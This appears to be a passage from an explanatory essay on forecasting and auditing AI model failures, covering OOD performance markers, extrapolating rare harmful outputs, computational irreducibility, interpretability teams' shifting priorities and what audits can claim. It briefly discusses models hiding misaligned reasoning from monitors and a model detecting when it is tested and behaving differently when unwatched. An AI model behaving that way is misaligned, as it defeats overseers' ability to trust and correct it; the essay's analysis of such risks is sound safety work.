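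Their marker comes from the last layer before a classifier's output, where the images of one class form a cloud of points. The researchers measured how many dimensions each cloud effectively fills, using only familiar images. They trained classifiers on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, froze everything except the output layer, and trained a new output layer on 100 different classes. They used accuracy on these new classes to measure OOD performance. Networks whose clouds filled fewer dimensions did worse. Across five architectures, the correlation between dimension and OOD performance ranged from 0.68 to 0.95, while for accuracy on the original classes it ranged from 0.12 to 0.76.

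They then took 20 published architectures, each available in an older and a newer version, and predicted which version would do better on nine other image collections. The marker-based predictions were right 73.02% of the time. Choosing the version with the higher accuracy on its original task was right only 37.22% of the time, which is worse than chance. But the newer version always had the higher original accuracy, so always choosing the older version would have been right about 63% of the time, roughly 10 percentage points less than the marker.

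This helps someone choose between two models, but it doesn't show which images either one will get wrong. Performance after training a new output layer is also different from performance on unfamiliar inputs with the network unchanged.

Another way to forecast a rare behavior is to extrapolate from prompts on which it is less rare. Suppose an auditor calculates that the riskiest of 1,000 prompts has a one in a million chance of producing a particular harmful answer, the riskiest of 10,000 has a one in 100,000 chance, and the riskiest of 100,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. If this trend continues, the riskiest of ten million prompts will produce the answer about one time in 100. A company could use this forecast to decide whether to release the model, although it doesn't reveal what the dangerous prompts look like. The forecast would fail if users found a trigger unlike anything in the auditor's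 sample, because the trend wouldn't reflect it.

### When running the model is the quickest forecast

A system is computationally irreducible if no calculation can predict its future faster than the system itself gets there. *The limited upside of interpretability*, a 2022 essay, argues that advanced AI agents will probably be computationally irreducible. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without simulating every day in between, but ecologists have no such shortcut for an ecosystem, because its future depends on countless interactions between organisms and their surroundings. The essay argues that a complex agent resembles an ecosystem, so studying its internal circuits provides no shortcut, and the most efficient way to learn what it will do is to run it in the exact environment where people will use it.

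The argument is an analogy and doesn't prove that any particular network is irreducible. Dead-end filling predicts most of the maze solver DT-Net's answers, so much of that network's behavior is reducible. Even an irreducible system could still have a description as short as Rule 30's, because irreducibility only rules out predicting the system faster than by running it.

If the argument is right, auditors have a practical problem, because running an agent in its exact environment may mean letting it act in the real world. A simulation is safer but isn't the same environment.

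The essay accepts that coarse predictions can work where exact ones fail. An ecologist may be able to predict roughly which species will make up a forest, but not which tree will fill a particular gap. But the essay expects such predictions to be limited in scope. A commenter replied that coarse predictions can still cover what matters most. Nobody can predict the moves of AlphaZero, a superhuman board-game program, without running it, but anyone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. Similarly, researchers might discover that a model is computing whether it is being tested, and conclude that it may behave differently when it isn't.

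Scattered errors can still be predictable in total. If a model has an independent 5% chance of error on each of a million inputs, a list of its errors would be very long, but their total will almost certainly be within 1,000 of 50,000. The total is less predictable when many errors share a cause, such as a large supplier changing its invoice format. Predicting the total is also not enough when a single failure would be a disaster.

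### A change of priorities at Anthropic

Companies that study their own models have had to decide how much effort to put into explaining them fully. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that looking inside models might let developers block all jailbreaks systematically instead of finding them one at a time. To do that, developers would need to describe when a model fails, including in cases nobody has seen.

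*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term goal of fully understanding how models work. The team now favors research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It focuses on detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and on finding the causes of unwanted behavior after it happens.

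Lindsey explains that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is going better. The tools that do this already support monitors at Anthropic, though they are not reliable enough to be the main safeguard. They are also needed more now because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people reading that reasoning may miss more. Investigators of recent incidents, including attacks on real computer systems, have also needed to know what a model was responding to when it acted.

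A year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar shift from ambitious reverse-engineering toward solving specific safety problems directly.

These decisions show that two leading teams expect partial tools to be more useful in the near term. They are weak evidence for the hypothesis, because teams in a hurry would choose quick methods even if full explanations were possible, and a full explanation would have to cover a model's successes as well as its failures. Of the four things an auditor may want, the new work mostly covers the kind of failure and the conditions under which it occurs, for failures that have already happened. A monitor can also catch a new failure as it happens, without a short description or a forecast.

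### What an audit can claim

Suppose the auditor of the invoice model finds that decimal commas account for nearly all its errors, and confirms this on new invoices. The company can then send invoices with decimal commas to an employee. The auditor still has to measure the error rate on the rest. If the model processes 10,000 of them without a mistake, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that its error rate on such invoices is below about 3 in 10,000.

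More often, a description will cover only some of the errors. Suppose 5% of invoices have decimal commas and account for 60% of all mistakes. If the overall error rate is 2%, the model is wrong on 24% of invoices with commas and about 0.8% of the others. The auditor can report both rates and recommend different treatment for each group, but should not attribute the remaining mistakes to the comma.

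If the auditor finds no description of the errors, the 2% error rate still holds for invoices like those in the test. The test can't support a claim about a new invoice format, and it can't rule out a rare but ruinous payment unless the number of clean tests is large enough. The report should state which patterns the auditor looked for and how much computation the search used. The company can still limit the harm by capping payments or requiring approval above a certain amount, since neither requires knowing which invoices the model will get wrong.

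A mechanistic estimate could eventually support a claim about failures too rare for testing to find. The audit report would have to list the assumptions behind the estimate, especially which parts of the network are assumed to be independent. There is not yet an established method for making such an estimate for a trained language model.
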